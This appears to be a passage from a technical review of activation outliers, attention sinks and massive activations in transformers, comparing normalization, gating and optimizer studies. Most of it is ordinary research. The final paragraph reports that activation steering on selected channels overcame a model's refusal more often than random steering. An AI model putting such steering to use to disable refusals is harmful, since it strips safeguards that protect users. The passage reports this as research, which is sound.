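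| All | yes | yes | 12.7 |
| Before attention only | yes | yes | 11.8 |
| Before the values only | yes | yes | 6.4 |
| Before queries and keys only | yes | yes | 2.5 |
| Before queries and keys only | yes | no | 64.0 |
| None (Outlier Protected) | yes | yes | 4.3 |

Removing norms does not fully explain why the Outlier Protected block has smaller outliers. Most of the improvement came with all the standard norms still in place, when scaling down the updates and normalizing the queries and keys cut kurtosis from 132 to 13. The model with most of its norms removed but no query-key norm still reached a kurtosis of 64, although its results varied widely between seeds.

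Removing norms did help once the other two changes were in place. He et al. point to the norms before the values and the feed-forward block. Without these norms, a block's update would grow in proportion to the stream, but the norms keep the update the same size. He et al. found that the norm before the values caused kurtosis to rise steeply early in training.

Lower kurtosis made the models easier to store in 8 bits. The paper's headline comparison, a perplexity of 14.87 against 63.4, comes from OPT models with 125 million parameters, and it changes both the block and the optimizer. The intermediate cases separate the two:

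| Block and optimizer | Kurtosis | Perplexity before quantization | Perplexity in 8 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, AdamW | 25.6 | 16.00 | 63.4 |
| Standard, SOAP | 5.1 | 14.80 | 16.43 |
| Outlier Protected, AdamW | 3.6 | 15.64 | 16.01 |
| Outlier Protected, SOAP | 1.2 | 14.71 | 14.87 |

The SOAP runs also used a higher learning rate and no dropout. Either change alone prevented most of the damage from quantization. Combining them reduced it to 0.16 points of perplexity.

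### When tokens look alike

He et al. explain the effect of block design through signal propagation, meaning how well differences between inputs survive as they pass through a deep network. In a transformer with poor signal propagation, the vectors of different tokens become more alike with each layer. In the extreme case, called rank collapse, they are all the same. He et al. use a mathematical identity to relate this similarity to kurtosis.

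Let X be a table of activations with n rows, one per token, and d columns, one per channel, scaled so that the average squared entry is 1. Two further tables follow from it:

- The token table XXᵀ holds the dot product of every pair of tokens. Its entries are large when tokens are alike.
- The channel table XᵀX holds the dot product of every pair of columns. Its diagonal entry for channel j is n × sⱼ², where sⱼ is the channel's root-mean-square value.

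The trace of a matrix, the sum of its diagonal, stays the same when the first factor of a product moves to the end. Hence

trace(XᵀX × XᵀX) = trace(XXᵀ × XXᵀ)

Both tables are symmetric, and for a symmetric matrix the trace of the square equals the sum of all squared entries. The two tables therefore have the same sum of squares. In the channel table, the diagonal contributes n² times the sum of all sⱼ⁴. Because the average of sⱼ² is 1, that equals n²d × kurtosis. Splitting off the diagonal gives

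n²d × kurtosis + squared off-diagonal entries of the channel table = squared entries of the token table

If all token vectors have the same length, the right-hand side is nd² when they are at right angles and n²d² when they are identical. Greater similarity between tokens raises the right-hand side, so the left-hand side must rise too.

However, it need not be the kurtosis. With two tokens and two channels, if both tokens are (1, 1), the right-hand side is 16. On the left, the kurtosis of 1 contributes 8 and the overlap between the channels contributes the other 8. If both tokens are (√2, 0), the right-hand side is still 16, but the kurtosis is 2, the maximum for two channels, and the overlap is zero. The tokens are equally alike in both cases, and the coordinates differ only by a 45-degree rotation.

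Similarity between tokens thus limits how high kurtosis can be. For tokens of equal length, the maximum is the number of channels times the average squared cosine similarity over all pairs. A model with 2,048 channels and a kurtosis of 1,000 must have tokens with a typical similarity of at least 0.7, but a model with tokens that similar could also have a kurtosis near 1. He and colleagues acknowledge this gap and call their argument "not fully rigorous". They also prove a version for channels that are independent and follow a bell curve, where kurtosis rises with similarity, but only to 3.

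Their measurements fit the account well for models trained with Adam. In the standard 1.2-billion-parameter model, the layer whose kurtosis exceeded 1,000 also had the most similar tokens, with an average similarity of over 0.8, and both quantities peaked at about the same time. Scaling down the block updates lowered both and cut peak kurtosis roughly tenfold, but raised perplexity by 0.2 points. In another test, He and colleagues put a single LayerNorm back at the end of an Outlier Protected model. Similarity and kurtosis rose in the last few blocks before the norm and barely changed in blocks farther from it.

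With SOAP and the Shampoo-style optimizer, the link no longer held, since tokens became more alike than under Adam but kurtosis stayed low. In the identity, larger overlaps between channels account for the difference. Many channels rose and fell together in those models, as in the (1, 1) case, while the Adam-trained models were closer to (√2, 0).

### Outlier-Safe Pre-Training

Park and colleagues combined changes to the optimizer and the architecture in a recipe called Outlier-Safe Pre-Training. It has three parts:

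- **Muon** trains most of the weights. Adam still trains the embedding tables, because running Muon on them would slow training by a further 6%.
- **Single-scale RMSNorm** replaces the d separate scales with one trainable number for the whole vector. Park and colleagues also tried norms without any trainable scale, but one slowed early training and another became unstable later.
- **Embedding projections** are trainable square matrices, one after the input embedding and one before the output layer. They spread any outliers from the Adam-trained embeddings over many channels. After training, a developer can multiply them into the embedding tables, so the finished model needs no extra layers.

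Park and colleagues tested the components on 1.4-billion-parameter models trained on 100 billion tokens. They report excess kurtosis, which is kurtosis minus 3, so a normal distribution has a value of 0.

| Optimizer | Single-scale norm | Embedding projections | Excess kurtosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | no | no | 1,818.56 |
| Muon for all weights | no | no | 361.35 |
| Muon, with Adam for embeddings | no | no | 1,575.12 |
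| Muon, with Adam for embeddings | no | yes | 703.23 |
| Muon, with Adam for embeddings | yes | no | 66.69 |
| Muon, with Adam for embeddings | yes | yes | 0.04 |

Using Adam only for the embeddings undid most of Muon's benefit. The embedding table writes to the residual stream first, and Park and colleagues conclude that outliers that form anywhere in the network spread through the rest of it.

The single-scale norm had a much larger effect here than in Elhage and colleagues' Adam-trained model, where it made no difference. With OrthoAdam, Kaul and colleagues also found low kurtosis only with a single scale. The early suspicion about γ was therefore partly right. Separate scales can tie outliers to channels, but Adam already does so, and removing the scales from an Adam-trained model changes little. Park and colleagues did not train an Adam model with the single-scale norm, so the comparison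 relies on experiments with different models.

In a final run on one trillion tokens, the full recipe kept kurtosis low throughout and took 2% more time than Adam. After 4-bit quantization, the resulting model averaged 35.7 on ten benchmarks, compared with 26.5 for an Adam-trained model of the same size. The model trained with the full recipe still had attention sinks but no longer had massive activations. Park and colleagues did not try larger models.

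### Gated feed-forward blocks and norm scales

Like norms and embeddings, feed-forward blocks can affect outliers. Dong, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting Outlier Dynamics in LLM NVFP4 Pretraining*, tracked large activations while training models in a 4-bit number format. They compared Qwen3, which uses ordinary softmax attention, with a model that uses gated linear attention, and identified SwiGLU as the source of outliers in the feed-forward blocks of both.

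SwiGLU is the gated design in Llama and many other current models. Each hidden unit has two sets of weights, "up" and "gate", and multiplies their results:

hidden unit = (x · up weights) × Swish(x · gate weights)

Swish leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and turns large negative ones into nearly zero. If the two sets of weights point in the same direction, the unit roughly squares large positive inputs along that direction, so an input of 20 gives about 400. Dong and colleagues found that the weights became steadily more aligned during training, and more so in Qwen3, which also had more outliers. Following earlier work, they attribute the alignment to long training with weight decay.

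Because of this squaring, doubling the preceding norm's scale γ on every channel that such a unit reads quadruples the unit's output. Dong and colleagues found scales mostly above 1 in models with softmax attention and below 1 in models with linear attention. They also found larger scales in small Qwen3 models than in large ones, whereas Dettmers and colleagues saw outliers become more widespread as models grew. These comparisons use finished models that differ in many ways, so they don't show that larger scales cause outliers.

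SwiGLU is neither necessary nor sufficient for outliers in the residual stream. He and colleagues found extreme outliers in models with ordinary feed-forward blocks, and Park and colleagues eliminated them in a Llama design, which uses SwiGLU. But He and colleagues left SwiGLU out of their 7-billion-parameter models because it was a known source of outliers. Their results at that size therefore don't show how well the Outlier Protected block would work with SwiGLU, which many developers now use.

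Developers may be able to reduce extreme activations without changing the architecture. *TWEO* describes a term added to the training loss that penalizes them. This term reduced the largest activations from over 10,000 to under 20, and models trained with it in 8-bit precision performed about as well as ordinary 16-bit models.

### Why block design matters if norms don't choose the axes

Elhage and colleagues concluded that normalization was not responsible for outliers, while He and colleagues concluded that it was partly responsible. Elhage and colleagues removed only the coordinate-dependent parts of LayerNorm and kept the division by the vector's size, whereas He and colleagues removed the division too. Dividing by size treats all directions alike, so it cannot align an outlier with a channel, but it can affect how large the outlier grows.

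*A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks* (2026) describes one way normalization could give rise to outliers. Suppose a vector has 4,096 entries of size 1. If one entry grows to 640, the root-mean-square rises from 1 to about 10, and normalization shrinks all the other entries to a tenth of their former size. The model can therefore use a single large value to shrink all the others at that token. The paper reports that removing outliers harms a model, but that giving it a gate to do the rescaling reduces them without loss of performance. This explains why outliers are large but not why they sit on single channels, since a large value along any direction would raise the root-mean-square by the same amount.

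The signal-propagation identity also separates size from position. Token similarity measures how concentrated the activations are in a few directions, and it does not change under rotation. Kurtosis is high only if those directions also line up with channels. Block design mainly affects the concentration, while Adam and the separate norm scales align the directions with channels. In the models trained with SOAP, the activations were concentrated but not aligned with channels, so token similarity was high and kurtosis was low.

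He et al. varied normalization and the optimizer in a small image classifier. Normalization raised kurtosis under both Adam and SGD, and Adam gave higher kurtosis than SGD with or without normalization.

These experiments did not measure refusal, but the account suggests that outliers and refusal may respond differently to block design. The refusal direction is the difference between average activations on harmful and harmless prompts, so any component equally strong on both cancels out. A block that makes all tokens' activations more alike could therefore enlarge the outlier channels and leave the refusal direction almost unchanged.

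## Do attention sinks cause the large activations?

Attention sinks and massive activations usually occur at the same tokens, but neither requires the other. Changes to normalization have removed massive activations from models that kept their sinks, and a change to the training loss made sinks rarer while the activations grew tenfold. Within a trained model, the massive activation generally comes first and helps to create the sink. During training, the sink may instead contribute to the massive activation, because it concentrates gradients on one token.

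### Why softmax produces sinks

An attention head computes its weights from the scores as follows:

weight of token j = exp(score of token j) ÷ sum of exp(score) over all visible tokens

A head's attention weights sum to one even if none of the tokens is useful. Suppose a head can see four tokens whose values, simplified to single numbers, are 0, 4, 4 and 4. If none of them is relevant, the head should ideally add nothing to the residual stream. With equal scores, each token gets a weight of 0.25 and the head outputs 3. Lowering all the scores equally does not help, because softmax depends only on the differences between them. Four scores of −10 give the same weights as four scores of 0. If the first token instead has a score of 5 and the others stay at 0, it becomes a sink, with a weight of 0.98, and the output falls to 0.08.

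The first token needs a larger score gap as the text gets longer. With 1,000 irrelevant tokens instead of three, a score of 5 gives the first token only 13% of the attention, and the token needs a score of about 11.5 to reach 99%. A sink therefore works best if its key is very easy to distinguish from all other keys.

This argument isn't specific to language, and Su and colleagues also describe sinks in image models, where attention collects on patches of plain background. The argument also explains why softmax-1, the variant Kaul and colleagues used, makes sinks unnecessary. Softmax-1 adds an extra 1 to the denominator, so four scores of −10 give a total weight below 0.0002, and the head can keep its output near zero without attending to any token.

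### A task that requires a sink

Ran-Milo (2026) proved this intuition for one kind of task in *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers*. Each sequence begins with a special start token. One later token, at a random position, is the "trigger", and the rest are ordinary. Three coordinates of each token's vector mark its type. At least two more hold random content, except in the start token, where they are zero. At the trigger, the model must output the average of all the tokens after the start token, up to and including the trigger. At every other position, it must output zero. Some heads in real models behave similarly, such as one Ran-Milo cites in Gemma 7B that responds to apostrophes and otherwise attends to the first token.

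The theorem covers a single layer of softmax attention. If the model's worst-case error is small enough, then with probability close to one it puts nearly all its attention on the start token at every position except the trigger. The proof works by contradiction:

1. Suppose that, at a position where the output must be zero, a substantial share of attention goes to an ordinary token.
2. The value matrix must then map that token to almost zero. Contributions from several tokens might cancel out, but the proof excludes this by considering shorter sequences.
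3. The same must hold for a whole range of possible content, including two tokens that differ clearly in one coordinate.
4. At the trigger, the model needs the same value matrix to pass on the content of these tokens. Since it maps both to almost zero, it cannot tell them apart, and the error is large.

ReLU attention, which sets negative scores to zero and does not force the weights to sum to one, can solve the task exactly with no attention on the start token. When Ran-Milo trained small models on sequences of 16 tokens, the softmax models developed sinks and the ReLU models did not.

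The result is much weaker for models with several layers. It guarantees a sink in at least one layer, at one or more positions, but does not identify which layer. In a trained model with four layers of four heads, one head gave the start token almost no attention. The theorem also assumes a model with only attention layers and no feed-forward blocks or normalization. It does not show how much of ordinary language modelling resembles the trigger task.

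The theorem does not require large activations either. The start token's vector is all zeros except for a single 1, so the sink depends on the token being recognizable, not on its having large values. Ran-Milo's task supplies this marker, but a real model has to create it. Ran-Milo suggests that a feed-forward block could easily write one into the residual stream, and a massive activation may be such a marker.

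### How a massive activation forms

Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Single Layer to Explain Them All*, traced how the first token's activations grow in Qwen3-4B, an open model from Alibaba. Before layer 7, they are about as large as other tokens' activations. In layer 7, they grow several hundredfold in two steps.

The normalization before the feed-forward block first divides each token's vector by its root-mean-square. This gives all the vectors the same length, so any remaining difference in length must come from the trainable scales γ. The first token's vector is concentrated on channels with large scales, so it leaves the normalization longer than the others. The feed-forward block then amplifies it much further. Shi and colleagues conclude that the feed-forward block produces the massive activation and that the normalization regulates its size.

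Sun and colleagues, in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, work out how the feed-forward block can single out one token. In Llama 2 7B, the block's output in each affected channel is approximately

output in channel k = λₖ × (s · h)²

where h is the token's normalized vector, s is a direction of length one, and λₖ is a large number that differs between channels. With 4,096 channels, h has a length of about 64. For a vector in a random direction, s · h is typically around 1, and so is its square. For a vector that points exactly along s, the square is 4,096. The affected channels share nearly the same s, which explains why they become large together and in fixed proportions.

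The first token reaches this direction because it can attend only to itself. Its attention weight on itself is always 1, so each attention block applies the same fixed matrix to it regardless of the text that follows. Training can shape that matrix so that almost any token ends up near s. In the seven Llama and Qwen models that Sun and colleagues tested, at least 98% of the vocabulary produced a massive activation in first position. Full stops and line breaks reach s in a similar way, because many heads in the early layers make them attend mostly to themselves. So a kind of concentrated attention does precede the massive activation, but it is the token's attention to itself, not later tokens' attention to it.

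Later blocks add a hundred to a thousand times less to the same channels, so the value persists until a block near the end adds its negative. In Qwen3 8B, block 14 of 72 introduces the massive activation, and blocks 70 and 72 cancel it. In Qwen2.5 7B, two blocks introduce it rather than one.

In between, every attention block reads a normalized copy. If one of 4,096 entries is 2,600 and the rest are 0.2, dividing by the root-mean-square turns them into 64 and 0.005. The key matrix's input is then almost entirely the large entry, so the key is nearly the same in every text. Sun and colleagues found that such keys usually occupy only one or two of a head's 128 dimensions. A head can easily learn queries that match this key better than they match ordinary keys, which creates the gap in scores that a sink needs.

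If the large entry were 26,000 instead of 2,600, it would still come out as 64. Beyond a certain size, a larger activation does not change attention, so this pathway cannot explain why massive activations become as large as they do.

### Which comes first?

In trained models, the order in which massive activations and sinks appear fits the view that the activations produce the sinks. Shi and colleagues found that sinks appear in the layer right after the one where the massive activation forms. When they switched off some of the channels that attention reads, choosing those with large normalization scales, the sinks weakened but did not disappear. Qwen3-4B's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, rose slightly, from 53.8 to 54.3. *Transient Reserves, Sink Dampers, and the Failure of Eigenvalue Reasoning* (2026) compared the layers where the activation and the sink each increase the most.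 The activation's largest increase came two layers before the sink's in GPT-2, one layer before it in Pythia, and in the same layer in Llama. It never came later, but the paper concludes that the causal direction depends on the architecture.

The order of layers does not show why training produces the large values in the first place. Chen, Lin and Yao (2026), in *Attention Sinks Induce Gradient Sinks*, argue that sinks cause them, through the gradients that flow backwards during training. The gradient that reaches a token's value vector is a weighted sum:

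gradient at token s = sum over later tokens t of (attention from t to s) × (gradient at t)

If 1,000 later tokens each give half their attention to the first token and their gradients agree, the first token receives 500 times the gradient of one later token. A token that gets 0.1% of each later token's attention receives a gradient only as large as that of one later token. In the models of 0.1 to 9 billion parameters that Chen and colleagues measured, the first token's gradient was typically 10 to 100 times the average for the next 31 tokens.

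A large activation counteracts this. When a gradient passes back through RMSNorm, its size is multiplied by at most the largest γ divided by the vector's root-mean-square. An entry of 2,600 that raises the root-mean-square from 0.2 to about 41 lowers that limit by a factor of about 200. Chen and colleagues see massive activations as a learned response that keeps the gradient manageable.

The bound shows that large activations would shrink the gradient, but not that training produces them for this reason. Chen and colleagues found better evidence by training models with V-scale, a modification that weakens the gradients flowing back through the value vectors, and with a control that changed only the backward pass. In both, the sinks remained and the massive activations shrank. Since the activations shrank even when only the backward pass changed, the gradients must have contributed to their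 size.

The two accounts are compatible because one describes how a trained model processes text and the other describes how training produced its weights. Neither explains why the large values appear in single channels, since RMSNorm's division scales all directions equally.

### Removing one without the other

Sun and colleagues tested the connection between attention sinks and large activations by training Llama-style models with 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, changing one part of the setup at a time. The sink ratio in the table is the share of heads whose average attention to the first token exceeds a threshold, usually 30%.

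| Change to the standard recipe | Perplexity | Sink ratio | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| Extra norm on each block's output | 9.8 | 44.7% | 520 |
| Extra output norm, input norm only on queries and keys | 10.0 | 42.0% | 92 |
| DynamicTanh instead of RMSNorm | 10.0 | 61.0% | 153 |
| Attention blocks instead of feed-forward blocks | 10.8 | 73.9% | 637 |
| No weight decay | 10.4 | 33.8% | 12,275 |
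| Heads with 8 dimensions instead of 128 | 11.3 | 4.1% | 291 |
| Loss only from position 1,024 onwards | 10.1 | 13.0% | 38,470 |

The three changes to normalization nearly removed massive activations but left the sinks in place. An extra norm on a block's output limits how much the block can add to the residual stream at once. DynamicTanh squashes each entry separately into a fixed range, so a single large entry cannot shrink all the others. The model with DynamicTanh used the first token as a sink even more often than the standard model did, so it must have made that token's key recognizable in some other way.

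The last row shows the reverse. When Sun and colleagues trained this model only on predictions with at least 1,024 tokens of context, sinks became much rarer and the largest activation grew tenfold. They conclude that sinks mainly help with predictions that depend on nearby words, because a head can use the first token to ignore distant text. When they computed the loss only from position 2,048 onwards, with the same maximum length, 1.2% of heads had a sink, yet the largest activation was still 7,193.

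A massive activation is thus neither necessary nor sufficient for a sink. These results are also hard to reconcile with Chen and colleagues' account, in which fewer sinks should mean less gradient pressure and smaller activations. However, a few strong sinks could still concentrate gradients, and changing which positions count towards the loss also changes the gradients. Sun and colleagues did not measure gradients, so their runs do not establish whether that account is right.

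The experiment with smaller heads is harder to interpret because the quality of the model fell along with the sinks and the large activations. Sun and colleagues attribute the loss of sinks to the fact that a head with only eight dimensions has little room to separate the sink's key from all the others. When they kept the total number of dimensions across heads constant, a model with 512 heads of 8 dimensions had a sink ratio of 11.0%, compared with 52.1% for one with 16 heads of 256 dimensions.

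### What gating does

If sinks exist because heads cannot output nothing, giving heads an off switch should remove them. Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, multiplied each head's output by a gate:

gated output = head's output × sigmoid(gate weights × current token's normalized vector)

Because the sigmoid function returns a number between 0 and 1, the gate can reduce the output to almost zero for one token and leave it unchanged for the next. Qiu and colleagues compared more than 30 variants, using models with 15 billion parameters, about 2.5 billion of them active per token, and ordinary models with 1.7 billion parameters. The best variant has a separate gate for each channel of each head. It cut the average share of attention on the first token from 46.7% to 4.8%, and in one layer from 83% to 4%. It also improved perplexity from 6.03 to 5.76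 in the 15-billion-parameter models.

*Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (Rizwan, Salam and Uddin, 2026) cites further results from the same comparison. With the best gate, the largest activation fell from an average of 1,053 to about 94. A gate that all heads share also reduced the activations, but the first token still received 30.1% of the attention.

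Sun and colleagues found almost the same pattern in their 7-billion-parameter models:

| Gate | Sink ratio | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| One per channel, depends on the current vector | 4.5% | 202 |
| One per head, depends on the current vector | 6.4% | 186 |
| One for all heads, depends on the current vector | 31.2% | 316 |
| One per channel, depends only on the token's embedding | 31.1% | 1,966 |
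| One per channel, same for every input | 42.2% | 1,922 |

Removing sinks required a separate, context-dependent gate for each head. A shared gate cannot turn off one head while another is active, so the heads still rely on a sink. But the shared gate did cut massive activations by more than 90%, and even a gate that ignores the input halved them.

A possible reason, based on Chen and colleagues' account, is that a gate multiplies both the head's output and the gradients that flow back through it, so it can reduce the gradient reaching the first token even if the sink remains. Kim, Shin and Park (2026), in *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes*, proved this for the value vectors and confirmed it in a gated model with about a billion parameters. They computed the first token's value gradient with and without the gate, keeping the attention weights and incoming gradients fixed, and found that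 it was far smaller with the gate in nearly every layer.

Kim and colleagues also followed massive activations during training. They trained Pythia-410m with and without the gate, using the same 15 billion tokens and optimizer settings. The gated version had smaller feed-forward blocks to make up for the gate's extra parameters. At each of 56 checkpoints, they averaged the largest activation in each layer across all layers. This average rose from 8.7 to 320.0 without the gate, but never exceeded 69.4 with it and ended at 67.4. At the end of training, the first token's share of attention was 8.4% without the gate and 1.3% with it, and its value gradient relative to other tokens was 25.4 without the gate and 5.7 with it. All three quantities were lower with the gate, which fits a causal chain from sinks through gradients to activations. But the gate acts on attention and gradients at the same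 time, so we cannot tell from this comparison which of the two mattered.

A gate has these effects only if the model learns to close it. Rizwan and colleagues trained models with about a million parameters for 1,500 steps. The gate reduced the largest activation from 74.9 to 36.2, but its effect on sinks was inconclusive. The first token's share of attention averaged 31.6% without the gate and 26.1% with it, while three ungated runs that differed only in their random seed ranged from 8.9% to 45.5%. The gates were mostly open, with an average value of 0.69, compared with 0.12 in Qiu and colleagues' model.

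Changing the training task had a clearer effect in these small models. The ungated models had to find an answer in a text and also predict every token along the way. When they only had to find the answer, the first token's share of attention fell to 4.9% and the largest activation fell to 26.2, while the models answered about as many questions correctly. This agrees with the softmax argument, since a head only needs a way to output nothing at positions where its output matters.

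### Which choices control sinks and which control size

Sinks depend mainly on whether a head has another way to output almost nothing. ReLU attention and a context-dependent gate for each head both provide one. Among models with ordinary softmax, head size and which positions count towards the loss had the largest effects on sinks. The size of massive activations depends more on normalization and weight decay, and almost any gate reduces it. Only the large differences in these tables are reliable, because Sun and colleagues report one figure per setting and the pilot by Rizwan and colleagues shows how much sinks can vary with the random seed.

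Attention design has less influence on the outlier channels that are large at ordinary tokens. These channels barely changed when Kaul and colleagues modified only the softmax. The gating and normalization experiments recorded only the largest value across all channels, so they show how far a developer can shrink a massive activation, but not whether the same change would move it to a different channel.

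## Do outlier channels carry meaning or only set scale?

Outlier channels affect the model at least partly through size alone, because a large value in one channel makes the next normalization shrink all the others. Some large channels also respond to particular topics or words, but the experiments that link these responses to a model's performance changed the scale at the same time. The evidence for an effect of size alone is clearest for massive activations, which can be replaced with a fixed number without any loss.

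Whether outlier channels carry meaning or only set scale affects how to interpret their overlap with safety behaviour. Suppose an outlier channel averages 130 on harmful prompts and 125 on harmless ones, while each of the other 4,095 channels differs by 0.1. The refusal direction, scaled to length one, then has a weight of 0.62 on the outlier channel, about 40 times the 1/64 expected if all channels had equal weight. The channel might store information about harm, or harmful prompts might produce slightly larger activations. Erasing the direction would not show which explanation is right, because it would remove more than a third of the channel's value and so change the size of every other input to the next block.

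### How one large value rescales the rest

In *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks*, Alibaba's Qwen team and several university researchers call this effect "outlier-driven rescaling" and call outlier channels "residual sinks", by analogy with attention sinks. A residual sink reduces the size of other channels through RMSNorm, much as an attention sink reduces the weight of other tokens through softmax.

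The division in RMSNorm is only half of the mechanism, because it gives every vector the same length. In the earlier example of one entry of 640 among 4,095 entries of 1, the ordinary entries shrink to 0.1 but the large one is still 64, so the vector as a whole is no shorter than any other. To give the next block a smaller input, the model must also suppress the outlier after the division. The Qwen team found that it does so through the trainable scales γ, which stay near 1 for most channels but can be as low as 0.006 for an outlier channel. With that scale, the numbers work out as follows:

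| Entry in the outlier channel | Same entry after normalization and scaling | Every other entry |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.006 | 1.00 |
| 640 | 0.38 | 0.10 |
| 1,280 | 0.38 | 0.05 |

Doubling the outlier from 640 to 1,280 halves all the other entries and leaves its own contribution almost unchanged. The Qwen team proves a general limit. If the outlier accounts for a fraction r of the vector's length, and its scale is at most ε times the largest scale, then

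root-mean-square of the output ≤ largest scale × √(1 − r² + ε²r²)

In the example with 640, r is 0.995 and the limit is 0.1. *Steering Video Diffusion Transformers with Massive Activations* (2026) derives the same shrinkage for video models and extends the result to LayerNorm. LayerNorm's mean subtraction shifts all the ordinary channels equally, so the differences between them still shrink.

If outlier channels matter only for their size, several large channels should be able to set the scale together. McClendon and colleagues tested this while training their 51-million-parameter model. They enlarged either the largest channel alone or the top 16 together, raising the token's root-mean-square by the same amount each time. Further training removed 73% of the excess when they had enlarged one channel and 71% when they had enlarged 16. Setting the largest channel to zero changed the root-mean-square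 by only about 5%. However, this model has many large channels of similar size, so the result may not hold for a fully trained model in which a few channels are far larger than the rest.

### Removing the outliers

Setting a large activation to its average over many texts preserves its size but removes any information it carries about a particular text, while setting it to zero removes both. Sun, Chen and colleagues tried both on the massive activations of Llama 2, in the layer where they first appear. With zeros, the 13B model's perplexity on Wikipedia text rose from 4.88 to 5,729, and the 7B model's became infinite. With averages, both models kept their original perplexity to two decimal places. The models' predictions therefore don't depend on any information these activations carry about the particular text. The experiment did not cover Dettmers's outlier channels, which are large at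 many more tokens.

The Qwen team studied both kinds of outlier by training models with 2 billion parameters on 120 billion tokens. In some runs they capped every activation in the residual stream at a fixed value, and in others they changed the normalization.

| Model | Largest activation | Final loss |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 6,000 | 1.964 |
| Activations capped at 1,000 | 1,000 | 1.970 |
| Activations capped at 100 or 10 | – | training failed |
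| DynamicTanh instead of RMSNorm | 73 | 2.216 |
| Gated attention | 2,800 | 1.957 |
| Gated attention, capped at 10 | 10 | 1.960 |
| Gated attention, DynamicTanh | 32 | 2.041 |
| Gated attention, DynamicTanh with a gate | 53 | 1.969 |
| Gated attention, PreAffine | 640 | 1.954 |
| Gated attention, GatedNorm | 430 | 1.951 |

Capping activations at a low value made training fail only in models without gated attention, so those models needed massive activations to support their attention sinks. Gated models have few massive activations, so a cap mainly affects their outlier channels. Capping at 10 raised their loss by 0.003. The Qwen team reports one figure per setting, so a difference this small could be noise.

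DynamicTanh, which stops channels from rescaling one another, did far more damage. But the version without gates trained successfully only at about a ninth of the standard learning rate, which could account for part of the gap. In the 7-billion-parameter models of Sun, Canziani and colleagues, the same replacement did not raise perplexity. Park and colleagues and He and colleagues also trained models with far smaller outliers and no loss of quality. The Qwen team's claim that outlier-driven rescaling is "essential" is therefore too strong. A transformer may need some way to control the size of its activations, but outliers are only one way to do that, and the Qwen team leaves open why the model needs rescaling.

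### Replacing outliers with a gate

GatedNorm provides the rescaling directly. After each normalization, two small matrices use the normalized vector to compute a number between 0 and 1 for each channel, and the model multiplies the channel by that number. In the gated-attention model, this cut the largest activation from 2,800 to 430 and slightly improved the loss. In a larger model, the scale γ farthest from 1 was 0.004 without the gate and 0.73 with it, so the model had largely stopped suppressing particular channels after normalization. This is good evidence that the models had used the outliers for rescaling.

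The better performance probably has a different cause. GatedNorm raised a 24.6-billion-parameter model's average score on 11 benchmarks from 52.7 to 54.8, and more than a third of the gain came from one mathematics test. When the Qwen team tried a gate that scales the whole vector by a single number, it reduced outliers about as much, but the model performed much like the one without a gate. Rescaling the whole vector is enough to make outliers unnecessary, but improving performance seems to require adjusting channels separately.

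PreAffine keeps the rescaling mechanism but moves the large numbers from the activations into the weights. It multiplies each channel by a trainable number before normalization, which can turn an ordinary activation into an outlier. In one model, channel 1326 had a multiplier of 7.19 before normalization and a scale of 0.06 after it. The residual stream of such a model would have smaller outliers, although one channel still rescales the others. Low kurtosis in the stream therefore doesn't prove that the mechanism is absent.

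### Channels that respond to topics

Roh, Cho and Kim (2026), in *Embracing Anisotropy*, argue that large channels hold information about the text. They looked for "domain-critical dimensions", which are channels that matter for a particular subject, using the 57 subjects of the MMLU test. For each subject, they took 50 questions to select channels and another 50 to test them. The selection needs no training:

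1. Average each channel's activation over all the tokens of a question, separately for each layer.
2. Take the absolute value and average it over questions and layers.
3. Keep the 100 channels with the highest scores.

To find out which channels the models needed, Roh and colleagues set one channel at a time to zero in every layer. Gemma-2-2b-it, a small Google model with 2,304 channels, normally answered 56.5% of the questions correctly. Zeroing the most damaging channel for each subject lowered its average to 42.0%. Qwen3-8B fell from 73.3% to 22.0%, about what guessing would score. The selection procedure found 89% of Gemma's ten most damaging channels.

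Several of the selected channels had recognizable roles. In Gemma, channel 334 was high on words that name the topic, such as "biology" or "Krebs", and channel 1046 was high on numbers and arithmetic symbols. In biology questions, 73 of channel 2106's 100 strongest tokens were biological terms, but in mathematics questions most were general words.

Such patterns show that a channel's value varies with the topic, but not that the model uses that value to identify the topic. The zeroing experiment cannot show this either, because it also changes the scale. Suppose a token has a value of 130 in channel 334 and values of magnitude 2 in the other 2,303 channels. Its root-mean-square is 3.4, and setting channel 334 to zero lowers it to 2. After normalization, every other channel is 1.7 times as large as before, which could worsen the model's output even if channel 334 held no information.

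Comparing subjects gives better evidence. Roh and colleagues zeroed channels selected for the subject being tested and, separately, channels of the same rank selected for a random other subject. At rank 3, accuracy fell by 5.2 points when they zeroed the subject's own channel and by 1.9 when they zeroed the other subject's. At rank 20, the drops were 1.1 and 0.2 points. If a channel only set a constant scale, zeroing it should reduce accuracy equally whether or not it was selected for the subject being tested. But the method selects channels that are large for a given subject, so zeroing a subject's own channels will tend to change the scale more. Replacing the channels with their averages, as Sun, Chen and colleagues did, would have shown whether the difference came from meaning or scale. *Embracing Anisotropy* does not report such a test.

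The selection also combines different kinds of channel. Channel 535 ranks among the top ten for both biology and mathematics, but it reaches 932 at the marker that begins every text and no more than about 15 at any later token of the example questions. This spike at the marker is a massive activation, and it was the same in every example question. Many of the other 100 channels are hardly outliers. In biology, the average magnitude is 115 for the top channel, 11 for the tenth and 1.9 for the hundredth, compared with 1.2 for all channels. The case that outlier channels carry meaning is most convincing for moderately large ones such as 2106.

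Roh and colleagues also tried to steer the model by adding a vector to its activations. For each subject, the vector was the model's average activations on questions it had answered correctly minus its average activations on those it had answered wrongly. Adding the vector to all channels raised accuracy by 1.5 points, and adding it only to selected channels raised accuracy by 3.1. However, to get the 3.1-point gain, they chose the number of channels for each subject that gave the highest accuracy on the test questions. With 100 channels for every subject, the gain was also 1.5 points, and with 500 it was 2.1. In the study's one safety task, steering the selected channels overcame refusal more often than steering the same number of random ones.

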